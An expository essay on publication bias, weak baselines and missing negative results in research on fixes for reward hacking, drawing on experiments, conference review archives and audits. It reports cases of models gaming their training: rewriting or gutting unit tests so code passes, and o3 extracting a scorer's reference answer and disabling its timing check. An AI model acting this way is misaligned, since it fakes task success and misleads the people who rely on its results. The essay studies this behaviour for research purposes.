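# Publication bias and missing negative results in research on reward hacking fixes

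## What reward hacking fixes promise and how a published record can mislead

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores highly on its training signal without achieving what its designers wanted the signal to measure. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in building large language models, and researchers have proposed many methods, called mitigations or fixes, to prevent reward hacking or make it rarer. A paper that proposes a fix normally reports that it worked. Readers cannot see how many other fixes failed and were never published, or how the successful one would have fared in a comparison the researchers did not run.

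### A model that rewrites its own test

In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Aria Wong trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medium and hard programming problems from the website Leetcode. For each problem, the training program ran the model's code and called run_tests(), a function that contained the test cases. The model earned the reward if its code passed. Wong left one loophole, which let the model replace the real run_tests() by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt named the function but did not mention the loophole.

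Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, it had found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. On the evaluation problems, 79% of the trained models' answers passed only the tests the models had rewritten, and another 14% solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway. Some replacement functions returned without checking anything. Others printed the test values or contained wrong test cases that matched the model's wrong answer.

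Wong could count all this because the model had no access to the full set of Leetcode tests. The proxy reward is the score a system trains on, here the result of whichever run_tests() ran. The true reward is the outcome the designers want, which Wong measured with the full tests. Even a good measure of the true reward is usually an approximation. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, makes this point about software repair tasks, where passing a hidden set of tests stands in for a correct repair.

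*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines hacking in terms of the true reward T(x, y) of answer y to prompt x and its proxy P(x, y). The proxy gap is T(x, y) − P(x, y), and hacking occurs when training makes the model more likely to give answers that raise P while lowering T. The two tend to rise together early in training, then diverge when the model reaches kinds of answer that the evaluator's builders hardly covered. This definition is stricter than the one in the opening sentence above. A chatbot that learns to pad its answers without harming the reader is hacking under the looser definition but arguably not under the stricter one, so two papers can use the term "reward hacking" to count different things.

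In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, developers train the reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and it then scores the model in training, called the policy. If the judges often preferred an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, the reward model may reward these features regardless of content. Researchers often call the hacking of a learned reward model overoptimization. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Wong's experiment used, a program such as a unit test or an answer checker supplies the score. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker that looks only at the final result leaves everything before it unexamined, so RLVR can still be hacked, though many people assume its objective signal makes it resistant.

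Reward hacking also occurs outside small models and deliberately leaky environments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code searched the running scorer for the reference answer, returned that answer, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. When asked ten times whether such a plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no every time. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the rate of exploitation rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. Gui removed the answer from an environment and reported in November 2026 that nearly every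 coding model tested still looked for it on hard problems.

### What the fixes do and what they have to show

Five families of fixes recur in the literature. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists three of these among the existing defences: KL penalties, ensembles and changes to the reward model. The other two, inoculation prompting and monitors, appear more often in recent work on coding.

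- A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from its starting model, so that it maximises the proxy reward minus β times the distance moved, where β sets the price.
- An ensemble trains several reward models and combines their scores, often cautiously, so that one model's blind spot does not decide the result.
- A redesigned reward model changes how the proxy itself works, for instance by stripping out its preference for long answers.
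- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that invites the hack, then removes the instruction when people use the model, in the hope that the hack goes with it.
- A monitor-based penalty uses a second model, or a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity, to flag suspected hacks and take reward away; a variant called screening drops the flagged answers from training.

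Evidence for a reward hacking fix has to show that hacking falls and that the model still learns the skill the training was for. Cutting hacking alone is easy, because a penalty harsh enough to stop the model from writing working code would do it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measure both in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They train each version ten times with different random seeds, which in their case set the order of the training data. They report the share of runs that ended in hacking and how well the trained model performs once they close the loophole. They also count a run as a failure if its rate of correct answers falls below half the model's rate before training.

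Their comparisons matter as much as their measures. They compare the treated model with the model before training, a model trained with the loophole but no fix, and a model trained without the loophole. The last indicates how much skill there was to learn. Without it, a fix that left the model barely better than before training could look like a success.

Researchers also have to count hacks with something other than the fix itself. METR warns that penalizing detected hacks rewards a model for hacks the detector misses, so a drop in flagged cases may not mean a drop in hacking. Researchers must also decide what counts as a hack, and their definitions differ. METR's reviewers counted o3's attempts to read an answer file that did not exist, though they conceded that this might not be cheating. Gui treats running a routine command that lists a project's whole history as honest work, even when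 it reveals later versions of the code. Wong and colleagues classify a training run as hacking at a given step when its exploiting answers outnumber its correct ones. These definitions are all defensible, which leaves an author room to pick, after seeing the data, the one that makes the fix look best.

### How true results can add up to a false picture

Publication bias means that whether results get published depends partly on what they show, so the published record differs from the research done. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a well-known social science study in which Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits followed experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation. They found that researchers never wrote up roughly two-thirds of the null results. These results never reached an editor and stayed in what the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the file drawer.

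According to Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, the usual machine learning paper tests whether a new method beats existing ones, and a negative result is a failure to show that it does. They distinguish new methods that fall short from established methods that turn out worse than people believed, and argue that the failures of established methods are better regarded and published more often. If that holds for reward hacking, a reader is more likely to learn that a well-known fix has a flaw than that an obscure one never worked. It also makes sense to count a finding as negative if it shows that a fix works only in narrow conditions. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests a way of confining what a model learns from suspected hacks to one part of the network. The method worked in a toy setting that used Wong's loophole but not in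 realistic settings.

Selective reporting happens within a single study, when authors show only the runs, settings or measures that favour their claim. Wong's 2025 benchmark paper, *Steering RL Training*, used three runs per setting. With a penalty from a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, one of the three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The paper reports that run. If it had left the run out, its numbers would still have been accurate, but readers would not have known that a model can learn to hack despite this penalty.

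A baseline is the simpler method, or the untreated model, that authors compare a new method with. If a team spends a month tuning a redesigned reward model but copies the strength of the competing KL penalty from someone else's code, the penalty is a weak baseline, and some of the apparent gain comes from the extra tuning. If the team never runs the KL penalty, the baseline is untested, and careful measurement of everything else can't show whether the new model beats it. Audits have found that weak baselines are common in at least some areas of machine learning. When gains are small, chance can also make a method look better than it is. Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of prize competitions in which several winners' margins were smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

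The obvious remedy is to repeat the work, through either a replication or an independent test, which people often confuse. A replication repeats an experiment as closely as possible, with the same model, data and prompts, to check the result. An independent test is any evaluation by people who did not propose the fix, and it may change the model or the task. Wong's trial of inoculation prompting was an independent test but not a replication. Earlier researchers had reported success with the technique on Qwen 2 7B using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Wong tried it under reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B and found modest protection, some loss of coding skill and large differences between runs. These results would cast doubt on the original finding if they came from a close replication, but because the conditions were different, they may only show where the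 fix stops working.

### What happens when journals accept papers before the results exist

Publication bias is hard to measure directly because papers that were never written cannot be counted, although conference archives preserve some rejected and withdrawn papers. Some psychology journals have offered a way around this problem since 2013 by accepting Registered Reports, a format that *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes in detail. Authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they do the research. Reviewers criticise the plan and the authors revise it. If the plan is good enough, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the outcome, provided that the authors follow the plan and interpret the results in line with the evidence.

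*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 Registered Reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 52-point gap cannot all be attributed to bias. Scheel and colleagues say only that a plausible factor is less publication bias, fewer inflated false positives, or both. Chambers and Tzavella offer two other explanations. Researchers who know their paper will be published whatever the result can test riskier hypotheses, which fail more often. The format may also attract unusually careful researchers, who would report their failures anywhere. Because researchers chose the format themselves, the comparison cannot separate these causes. Still, 96% is strangely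 high, since a field would need extraordinary foresight and very large samples to be right that often.

Machine learning has no such pair of literatures to compare. Karl and colleagues note that even preregistration, in which researchers fix a plan in advance without any promise of publication, has not caught on there. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) is an exception, a preregistered study on this subject. A psychologist also typically settles on a hypothesis and then tests it, whereas someone building a fix adjusts it until it works and writes up the last version. That is a reasonable way to build a fix, but it is a poor way to find out how often such fixes work, and it would produce a high share of positive papers even if nobody did anything wrong. The psychology figures therefore show how large the distortion could be, but the 52 points are not an estimate for reward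 hacking.

### Fifty imaginary fixes

Suppose researchers test 50 fixes, ten of which work. In their experiments, a fix that works has an 80% chance of looking successful (the power), and a useless fix has a 15% chance (the false positive rate). Suppose also that all the apparent successes are published, along with a tenth of the apparent failures.

| | Looks successful | Looks like a failure | Total |
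|---|---|---|---|
| Fix works | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Fix does not work | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| All fixes tried | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| Published | 14 | 3.6 | 17.6 |

About 80% of published results are positive (14 of 17.6), but 28% of all results, published or not, looked successful, and only 20% of the fixes work.

Of the 14 published successes, eight are right and six are wrong. Publishing every failure would not change those numbers here, but it would let readers infer that a typical fix fails and give them reason to doubt the 14. Published successes become less reliable when something raises the false positive rate, such as selective reporting or weak baselines. At a rate of 30%, 20 fixes look successful and only eight of them work.

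Unpublished failures mislead readers about a single fix when several teams try it. If five teams independently test a useless fix, each with a 15% chance of a false success, the chance that at least one team sees a success is about 56%. If that team publishes and the other four don't, the published record contains one positive paper and no evidence against the fix.

Suppose new teams, with no contact with the original ones, retested the 14 successes with the same power and error rate. On average, 6.4 of the eight good fixes and 0.9 of the six bad ones would pass again. About 88% of the fixes that passed both rounds would work, compared with 57% after the first round. This assumes that the second round does not repeat the first round's mistakes, which is optimistic if everyone uses the same leaky environment or weak baseline.

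### Grading a claim without a meta-analysis

Researchers in medicine and psychology would usually approach such a question with a meta-analysis, in which they pool the results of many studies to estimate an average effect and check for signs that some studies are missing. Repeated searches, most recently in December 2026, found no meta-analysis of reward hacking fixes, though they did turn up benchmarks and surveys, such as that of Wang and colleagues. Pooling would be hard anyway because one paper reports the share of training runs that hacked, another the share of answers, and a third the score from a reward model. Evidence on each fix has to come from individual tests, and it falls into four grades.

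- Supported by independent tests: people who did not propose the fix found that it cuts hacking and keeps the skill, under conditions like those its authors had in mind.
- Supported within limits: the fix held up for some models or tasks and weakened elsewhere, or it cut hacking at a real cost in skill.
- Contradicted: independent tests found no benefit over an untreated model or a simple baseline, in conditions where the original claim implied one.
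- Not independently tested: all the evidence comes from the people who proposed the fix. This counts neither for nor against it, and each of the 14 imaginary successes would start here, the six false ones included.

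## What conference review archives show about rejected and withdrawn papers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full-length papers much as journals do in other fields. One of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), puts every submission online with its reviews and leaves it there after a rejection, so anyone can read why reviewers turned down a reward hacking fix. But the archive leaves out experiments that nobody wrote up and submitted, and finished machine learning papers usually claim that their methods work. The archive therefore mostly adds more claims of success to the published record, along with reviewers' doubts about them.

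### How OpenReview works

ICLR handles its reviews on OpenReview, a website that a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst created in 2013. Three to five reviewers usually read each paper. Each reviewer summarizes the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, asks questions, and scores it overall and for soundness, presentation and contribution. The authors reply in a rebuttal, sometimes with new experiments, and reviewers can then change their scores. An area chair, who oversees a group of papers, weighs the exchange and recommends a decision. The public can read all of this except the reviewers' names.

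Other conferences publish less. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three policies. A closed conference releases only the final versions of accepted papers, as the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) did until 2025. A partially open conference also releases the reviews of accepted papers, but lets a rejected paper's authors decide whether to make it public. NeurIPS, another of the largest conferences, works this way. ICLR is fully open.

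Under the NeurIPS rule, authors choose which rejected papers become public, so those papers are a poor sample of all rejections. Neumann (2025) warns of this bias in *The Best Rejected Papers*, which uses a dataset linking 38,262 ICLR and NeurIPS submissions to citation records. Many authors would rather keep a bad review private. For *Paper Copilot*, Yang, Wei and Pei (2025) asked 1,860 authors at four conferences whether they would release their review scores anonymously, and 59.9% agreed, though this would expose them much less than releasing a rejected manuscript under their own names.

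Even ICLR's records have gaps. OpenReview keeps earlier versions of a paper but overwrites earlier versions of a review, so a low score that a reviewer later raised disappears unless someone saved a copy. Yang and colleagues built their archive partly to save such copies. In November 2025, during reviewing for ICLR 2026, a bug in OpenReview exposed the identities of authors and reviewers, and ICLR learned that a dataset covering 10,000 submissions was circulating. After reports of threats and attempted collusion, the organisers froze the discussion, reset every score to its value before the rebuttals and assigned new area chairs. The archived scores for that year therefore do not reflect any missing comparisons that teams ran in response to criticism.

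### What happened to 19,525 submissions

ICLR accepted 27.4% of the valid submissions to its 2026 conference. Authors withdrew about a quarter of the papers, and the organisers desk-rejected several hundred for breaking rules on procedure or content. ICLR accepted 38.9% of the remaining 13,763 papers. The table compares the official figures from ICLR's retrospective with an independent count from Paper Copilot, a website maintained by Yang and colleagues' project.

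| Outcome at ICLR 2026 | Official count | Paper Copilot's count |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,355 | 5,343 |
| Rejected after review | 8,408 | 8,452 |
| Withdrawn by the authors | 5,042 | 5,096 |
| Desk rejected | 779 | 903 |
| Sum of these categories | 19,584 | 19,794 |
| Total submissions as stated | 19,525 | 19,809 |

Neither column adds up exactly. The official categories exceed the stated total by 59, and ICLR gives no reason. The discrepancies are small, and the choice of count changes the acceptance rate by less than half a percentage point. On either count, well over two papers were not accepted for each one that was.

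The choice between 27.4% and 38.9% matters more. The higher figure leaves out withdrawn papers, which reviewers mostly considered weak. On ICLR's ten-point scale, withdrawn papers averaged 3.36 in Paper Copilot's data, compared with 3.96 for rejected papers and 5.39 for accepted papers. Many authors seem to withdraw when they expect a rejection. Withdrawals rose from 6% of submissions in 2018 to 26% in 2026, so a study that covers only decided papers now misses a large part of the archive.

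At least one large study appears to have left out withdrawn papers. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, analysed what they describe as the complete ICLR record from 2017 to 2025. They count 8,629 submissions for 2025, whereas Paper Copilot lists 11,672, including 2,993 withdrawals. The difference of 3,043 is close to the number of withdrawals, so the study probably excluded nearly all of them. That may be harmless in a study of how area chairs decide, but it would be a serious fault in a search for claims that went unpublished.

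Authors sometimes withdraw papers for reasons other than a failed experiment. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers* describes a study of brain activity that its authors withdrew after reviewers found invented references, some listing "Jane Doe" as a co-author. Another team withdrew its paper on fine-tuning compressed models in protest after four reviewers recommended rejection, accusing them of using AI tools to write feedback without reading the paper. Desk rejections are no more informative about results. ICLR desk rejected every 2026 submission in which its organisers confirmed a nonexistent reference, which partly explains the high number of desk rejections that year.

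### What reviewers say about baselines

Weak baselines are a common complaint in ICLR reviews. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) gathered nearly 75,000 reviews from the 2024 and 2025 conferences and sampled 4,000 papers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the criticisms in each review into fixed categories, such as novelty, method, writing and experiments, each with subcategories. Two academic experts helped refine the categories, and GPT-4o's labels agreed fairly well with human labels.

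Reviewers' most frequent criticisms of experiments included insufficient or weak baselines, too few datasets, missing ablations (tests that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters) and poor reproducibility. Such flaws, along with unclear writing, dominated the reviews of low-rated papers.

To see which criticisms went with low scores, Kargaran and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that sorted reviews into four score groups by their length and the categories they mentioned. Criticism of novelty had the largest average weight at 0.47, followed by criticism of experiments at 0.32 and the length of the weaknesses section at 0.25. The weights show how closely a kind of criticism tracks the score, not what share of papers received it, and the 0.32 covers all experimental complaints, not only those about baselines. The model predicted scores only roughly, reaching 0.49 on a measure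 of accuracy where 1 is perfect. Word counts alone reached 0.43, so including the content of the criticism improved the prediction only a little.

Reviewers' requests for baselines can't be used to calculate a rate of weak baselines, because a reviewer can demand an irrelevant comparison or overlook an obvious one. In the protest withdrawal that The Decoder describes, the reviewers objected to missing experiments, among other things, and the authors disputed those objections. A request for more baselines is also easy to write about almost any paper, which matters when language models write some of the reviews. ICLR ran two detectors on all its 2026 reviews and alerted area chairs to those that both flagged as entirely machine-written, but let the chairs decide what to do about them.

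Acceptance is also weak evidence of a good comparison. Reviewers wrote an average of 175 words about the weaknesses of papers that ICLR accepted as posters, its ordinary form of acceptance, compared with 206 for rejected papers and 220 for withdrawn ones. Reviewers evidently saw plenty of faults in accepted papers, so the reviews of a published fix are worth reading along with the paper.

Rebuttals let authors add what was missing. In 2025, reviewers raised 23% of their scores after the rebuttal stage and lowered about 1%. ICLR accepted 56% of the papers whose average score rose, compared with 8% of those whose average stayed the same. Scores tended to be higher when replies backed a clarification with evidence. Adding experiments at this stage may improve a paper, but a fair test is harder because authors have about two weeks to run a rival method and know that acceptance may depend on beating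 it. Kargaran and colleagues did not examine how carefully authors tuned the baselines they added. About a third of the authors whom Rao and colleagues surveyed agreed that open reviewing pushes them into additional, unnecessary analyses or experiments.

### Why some authors stay away from open archives

A public archive can also affect what people submit to it. Rao and colleagues' survey in August and September 2025 received 2,385 completed responses, mostly from people who had both written and reviewed papers for leading conferences. Respondents ranked five possible effects of publishing rejected submissions and their reviews. About 42% put resubmission bias first, which is when reviewers judge a paper more harshly because they know another conference has rejected it. Only 27.1% wanted conferences to release all rejected manuscripts.

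In the same survey, 28.4% of authors said they sometimes avoid submitting to fully open conferences. Of the 411 people who explained why, 235 mentioned resubmission bias. Some had seen reviewers paste in old reviews word for word after the authors had substantially changed the paper. Others worried that a careless or hostile review would stay attached to their work permanently, or held back papers they considered unfinished.

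The true share of authors who avoid open conferences could well be higher than 28.4%. ICLR's organisers sent the survey to people involved in ICLR 2025, so researchers who always avoid ICLR had little chance to answer. However, people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, which would have inflated the figure.

ICLR's archive probably makes reward hacking fixes look more successful than the full body of work would. A team with a shaky result can leave it unsubmitted or send it to a partially open conference, where a rejection stays private unless the team chooses to make it public. How often this happens is unknown. Rao and colleagues asked authors whether and why they held papers back, but not whether those papers reported negative results, and authors can just as easily withhold an unfinished paper with a positive result.

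### Tracing five fixes

Tracing individual fixes takes more work than the archive's size suggests. The small sample here consists of papers that propose a method against reward hacking, or against a reward model bias that a policy could exploit, and that have a public page recording a conference decision or a withdrawal. Searches up to December 2026 found five such papers, but this is not a complete list.

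Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) proposed a method called AdvPO in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. AdvPO uses the last layer of a reward model's network to estimate how unreliable the model's score is. It then trains the policy to do well even if the true reward is lower than the score, within the range of that uncertainty. The paper appeared in March 2024 as a preprint, which is posted without waiting for peer review. In an early version, Zhang and colleagues introduced AdvPO as "a novel solution to the pervasive issue of reward over-optimization". A later version gives more prominence to the uncertainty estimate.

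NeurIPS accepted AdvPO as a poster in 2024 under another title, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. The abstract opens with the same words as that of the later preprint, which kept the old title. Someone who searched the proceedings for the preprint's title would miss the poster and might conclude that the paper never passed review. Neumann had the same problem on a larger scale, where exact title matching linked about 80% of submissions to a public paper and changed titles were one of the main reasons matches failed. Authors rename papers for many reasons, so AdvPO's new title is not evidence that reviewers doubted its results.

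The other paper with a complicated history is *Mitigating Attention Hacking in Preference-Based Reward Modeling via Interaction Distillation*, in which Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models go wrong partly because they read the two answers in a pair separately. Their fix trains the reward model to imitate a teacher model that looks at both together. They posted the preprint on 4 August 2025, withdrew it on 17 September and restored it on 13 January 2026. When they withdrew it, they commented that the paper was "not suitable for this topic" and that they needed to "adjust the context", but they didn't say whether the experiments held up. The abstract of the withdrawn version still claims more stable and generalizable reward signals than leading alternatives. The paper was withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv, with no reviews attached, so a reader who found it that autumn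 could not have told whether the reason was a change of framing or a serious error.

ICLR accepted the remaining three papers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) combines several reward models. *RRM* (Liu et al., 2025) changes how reward models are trained. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li et al., 2026) tries to remove reward models' preferences for length, flattery and particular formats.

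| Paper | Claim | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | AdvPO reduces overoptimization on two standard datasets | Accepted at NeurIPS 2024 under a new title |
| Zang and colleagues | Reward signals are more stable than with leading alternatives | Preprint withdrawn in 2025, restored in 2026 |
| Coste and colleagues | Ensembles help against overoptimization | Accepted at ICLR 2024 |
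| Liu et al. | The reward model is more accurate and yields better policies | Accepted at ICLR 2025 |
| Li et al. | Three biases shrink and RLHF results improve | Accepted at ICLR 2026 |

All five papers claim success, including the one its authors withdrew. We can't use the four acceptances to estimate how often conferences accept fixes, because conference proceedings are the easiest place to find such papers. The table has no column for reviewers' complaints about baselines because its sources, proceedings pages and revision histories, contain no reviews, so we also can't use these five papers to estimate how common those complaints are.

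A researcher could build a better sample from a dataset of ICLR 2026 submissions on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The dataset includes titles, abstracts and reviews, and it marks withdrawn papers. It lists the others as still under review, so the researcher would have to add the final decisions from OpenReview. The researcher would then search the abstracts for reward hacking and related terms, discard papers that only measure the problem, and have two people independently record what each remaining paper claims and what its reviewers said about baselines.

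### What a complete count could establish

Someone who read the reviews of papers on reward hacking fixes from every year of ICLR could learn how often reviewers thought a fix lacked a fair comparison and whether such papers fared worse than others. OpenReview keeps old versions of each paper, so they could also check whether a fix's advantage shrank when its authors added the missing baseline. That would be more useful than the complaint itself, because it would show how much the missing comparison mattered.

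Researchers could look for reviewer bias against negative results by comparing papers that report a failed fix with papers that report a successful one. Small samples would make bias hard to detect. If only five papers that received a decision reported failures, and each had the same 38.9% chance of acceptance as any other ICLR 2026 paper, all five would be rejected about 9% of the time by chance. Matching papers on their soundness scores would only partly separate bias from poor quality, because a reviewer who dislikes a negative result may also give the paper a lower soundness score.

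Researchers could also check which rejected papers reappeared elsewhere with the same claims. Neumann found that submissions with no public version outside OpenReview were mostly rejected or withdrawn. Jung and colleagues found that papers with an arXiv preprint were accepted at higher rates than papers without one. Readers who rely on preprints and proceedings therefore see a set of submissions that did better in review than the rest.

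A count of this kind would not reveal what share of fixes work, because reviewers also reject good papers. Neumann points to RoBERTa, a language model whose paper ICLR rejected in 2020 and other researchers have since cited more than 20,000 times. A reviewer's doubt is also not an independent test, because reviewers judge papers without rerunning the experiments. If reviewers suspected a weak baseline in a fix that nobody else has tested, its grade would still be "not independently tested", but readers would have a specific reason for caution.

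Kargaran and colleagues argue that ICLR's openness protects studies of its reviews from survivorship bias, the error of studying only what made it through a selection. This is true for selection after submission, but most negative results may disappear before then. If the researchers in the example of fifty imaginary fixes never wrote up their unpublished failures, even a perfect archive would add nothing to the published record. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits could count unwritten null results because they started with a list of funded experiments, but a conference archive covers only work that was written up and submitted.

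## Audits of weak baselines in machine learning

A reviewer can suspect that a baseline is weak, but confirming it requires checking the numbers or rerunning the comparison. Researchers have done this in a few areas of machine learning, but their audits do not cover reward hacking fixes. The closest audits cover reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which uses the same algorithms and often the same small models as work on fixes.

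### Solvers for fluid equations

The most systematic audit comes from computational physics. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined neural networks that solve the partial differential equations of fluid flow. Numerical methods refined over decades already solve these equations approximately, so a neural network is worth using mainly if it is faster. Papers therefore usually report a speed-up over a standard method.

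McGreivy and Hakim set two conditions for a fair comparison between a machine-learning method and a standard solver. The two must be compared at equal accuracy or equal runtime, because a standard solver also runs faster at lower accuracy. The standard solver must also be efficient for the equation being solved. They counted a paper's baseline as weak if the comparison failed either condition.

The search covered the publications of 258 researchers and everything that cited two key articles. By April 2023 it had found 358 candidates, of which 82 compared a network's speed with that of a standard method and met the other criteria. The review excluded physics-informed neural networks, a popular approach already known to be much slower than standard solvers at this task.

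Of the 82 articles, 76 (93%) claimed to beat the standard method, four reported doing worse, and two reported similar or varied results. Of the 76 that claimed to beat it, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a fair one, and two were doubtful. Comparisons with fair baselines tended to show smaller gains.

A method that was tested against a weak baseline may still beat a strong one, so McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger standard solvers. The standard solver did better in seven. One network went from 24 times faster than the standard solver to 10 times slower, and another went from 1,000 times faster to seven times faster. McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked highly cited papers on simple problems, so seven in ten should not be read as the rate for all 76 papers.

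McGreivy and Hakim also looked for missing negative results. In a random sample from the wider literature, 232 abstracts mentioned how well a method had performed; 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both positive and negative ones, and none gave only negative ones. They then compared their 76 articles with 60 papers on physics-informed networks, whose authors, they argue, know that their method is slower than standard solvers. Relative speed was mentioned in 80% of the first group's abstracts and 8% of the second's. Part of this gap arises because an article could enter the first group only if it compared speeds somewhere. It is more telling that only seven of the 60 papers mentioned relative speed anywhere in the text.

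### Starting models that scored too low

Papers on reinforcement learning for language models usually compare a trained model with the same model before training. The baseline score can be too low because a model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong if the grading program can't read its answer or if it hits the length limit before finishing. Training soon teaches the model the expected format, and the higher score can then be mistaken for better reasoning.

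In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven papers that had drawn a lot of attention on X. They compared the score each paper reported for its model before training with the figure from the model's developer or a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers had reported starting scores that were far too low, and in several cases the trained model scored below the correctly measured starting score. Chandak and colleagues suspected a mix of causes, including answer formats, faulty parsing, poor sampling settings and short output limits. They admit that some of the developers' scores came from prompts with worked examples, which is not entirely fair to a model tested without any. But they argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt that requires no training.

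In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics. They reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the same model at 64.3%.

| What earned the reward | Gain over the reported start (49.4) | Score after training | Gain over the standardised start (64.3) |
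|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | +29.1 | 78.5 | +14.2 |
| Chance alone | +21.4 | 70.8 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in the expected format | +13.8 | 63.2 | −1.1 |

Measured against the higher starting score, half of the gain from correct rewards disappears, and the model that learned only to put its answers in a box ends up slightly worse than it began. But the last column mixes two evaluation set-ups. A set-up that adds 15 points to the starting model's score might also raise the trained model's score, and only running both models through the same test would settle that. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without rerunning the models, so their audit leaves the size of the gains uncertain but does not show that the gains are false.

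Weak baselines are still a problem. *A-RSI* (2026) re-examined MM-Zero, a method for training models that work with both images and text. With a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, the trained model beat the untrained one by 4.18 points across eleven tests. Doubling the limit raised the untrained model's score by 2.00 points, so about half of the apparent benefit was available without training.

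### Small tests and chance

Scores also vary from run to run, especially on short tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used when the trained models generate answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, where each question is worth 3.3 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also shifted scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware shifted them by up to 8.

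Their figures allow a rough estimate of how often chance alone would produce a success. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a common starting model, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If a team tests the model once before and once after a treatment that has no effect, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. The treated model will therefore score at least 7 points higher about 15% of the time, which matches the false positive rate in the example of fifty imaginary fixes. If the team averages ten runs before and ten after, the chance drops below one in a thousand. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

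Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under one set-up. The reported gains for Open-RS, a DeepSeek model with further training, were 10–15% on several tests, but the retest showed no significant improvement. Among the models trained from the same DeepSeek model, only DeepScaleR improved reliably across tests. Training improved the Qwen2.5-Math models more, and some gains held up under careful measurement. One method, Oat-Zero, raised the 7B model's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to 79.4%. It also raised the score on AIME'24 by 7.3 points, but on AIME'25 by only 0.1, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpreted as overfitting to the older test.

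### Why random rewards can raise a score

The strangest result is in the middle row of the table above. Shao and colleagues tossed a virtual coin to decide whether to reward each answer, regardless of whether it was correct, yet the reported gain was nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Their first release, in May 2025, reported gains of 24.6 points from correct rewards and 15.8 from random ones, according to a co-author's post on Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. *Spurious Rewards*, the paper published at the ICML conference in 2026, reports 29.1 and 21.4.

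Random rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models. In a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models can come from rewards that don't reflect any improvement in ability. A team that tests a new training method only on Qwen could easily credit the method with gains that almost any training would have produced.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to reason by writing Python code, which it cannot run. Before training, about 65% of its answers used such code, and these were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. This increase can explain only part of the gain, however. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 percentage points, and even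 a rise to 100% less than 12.

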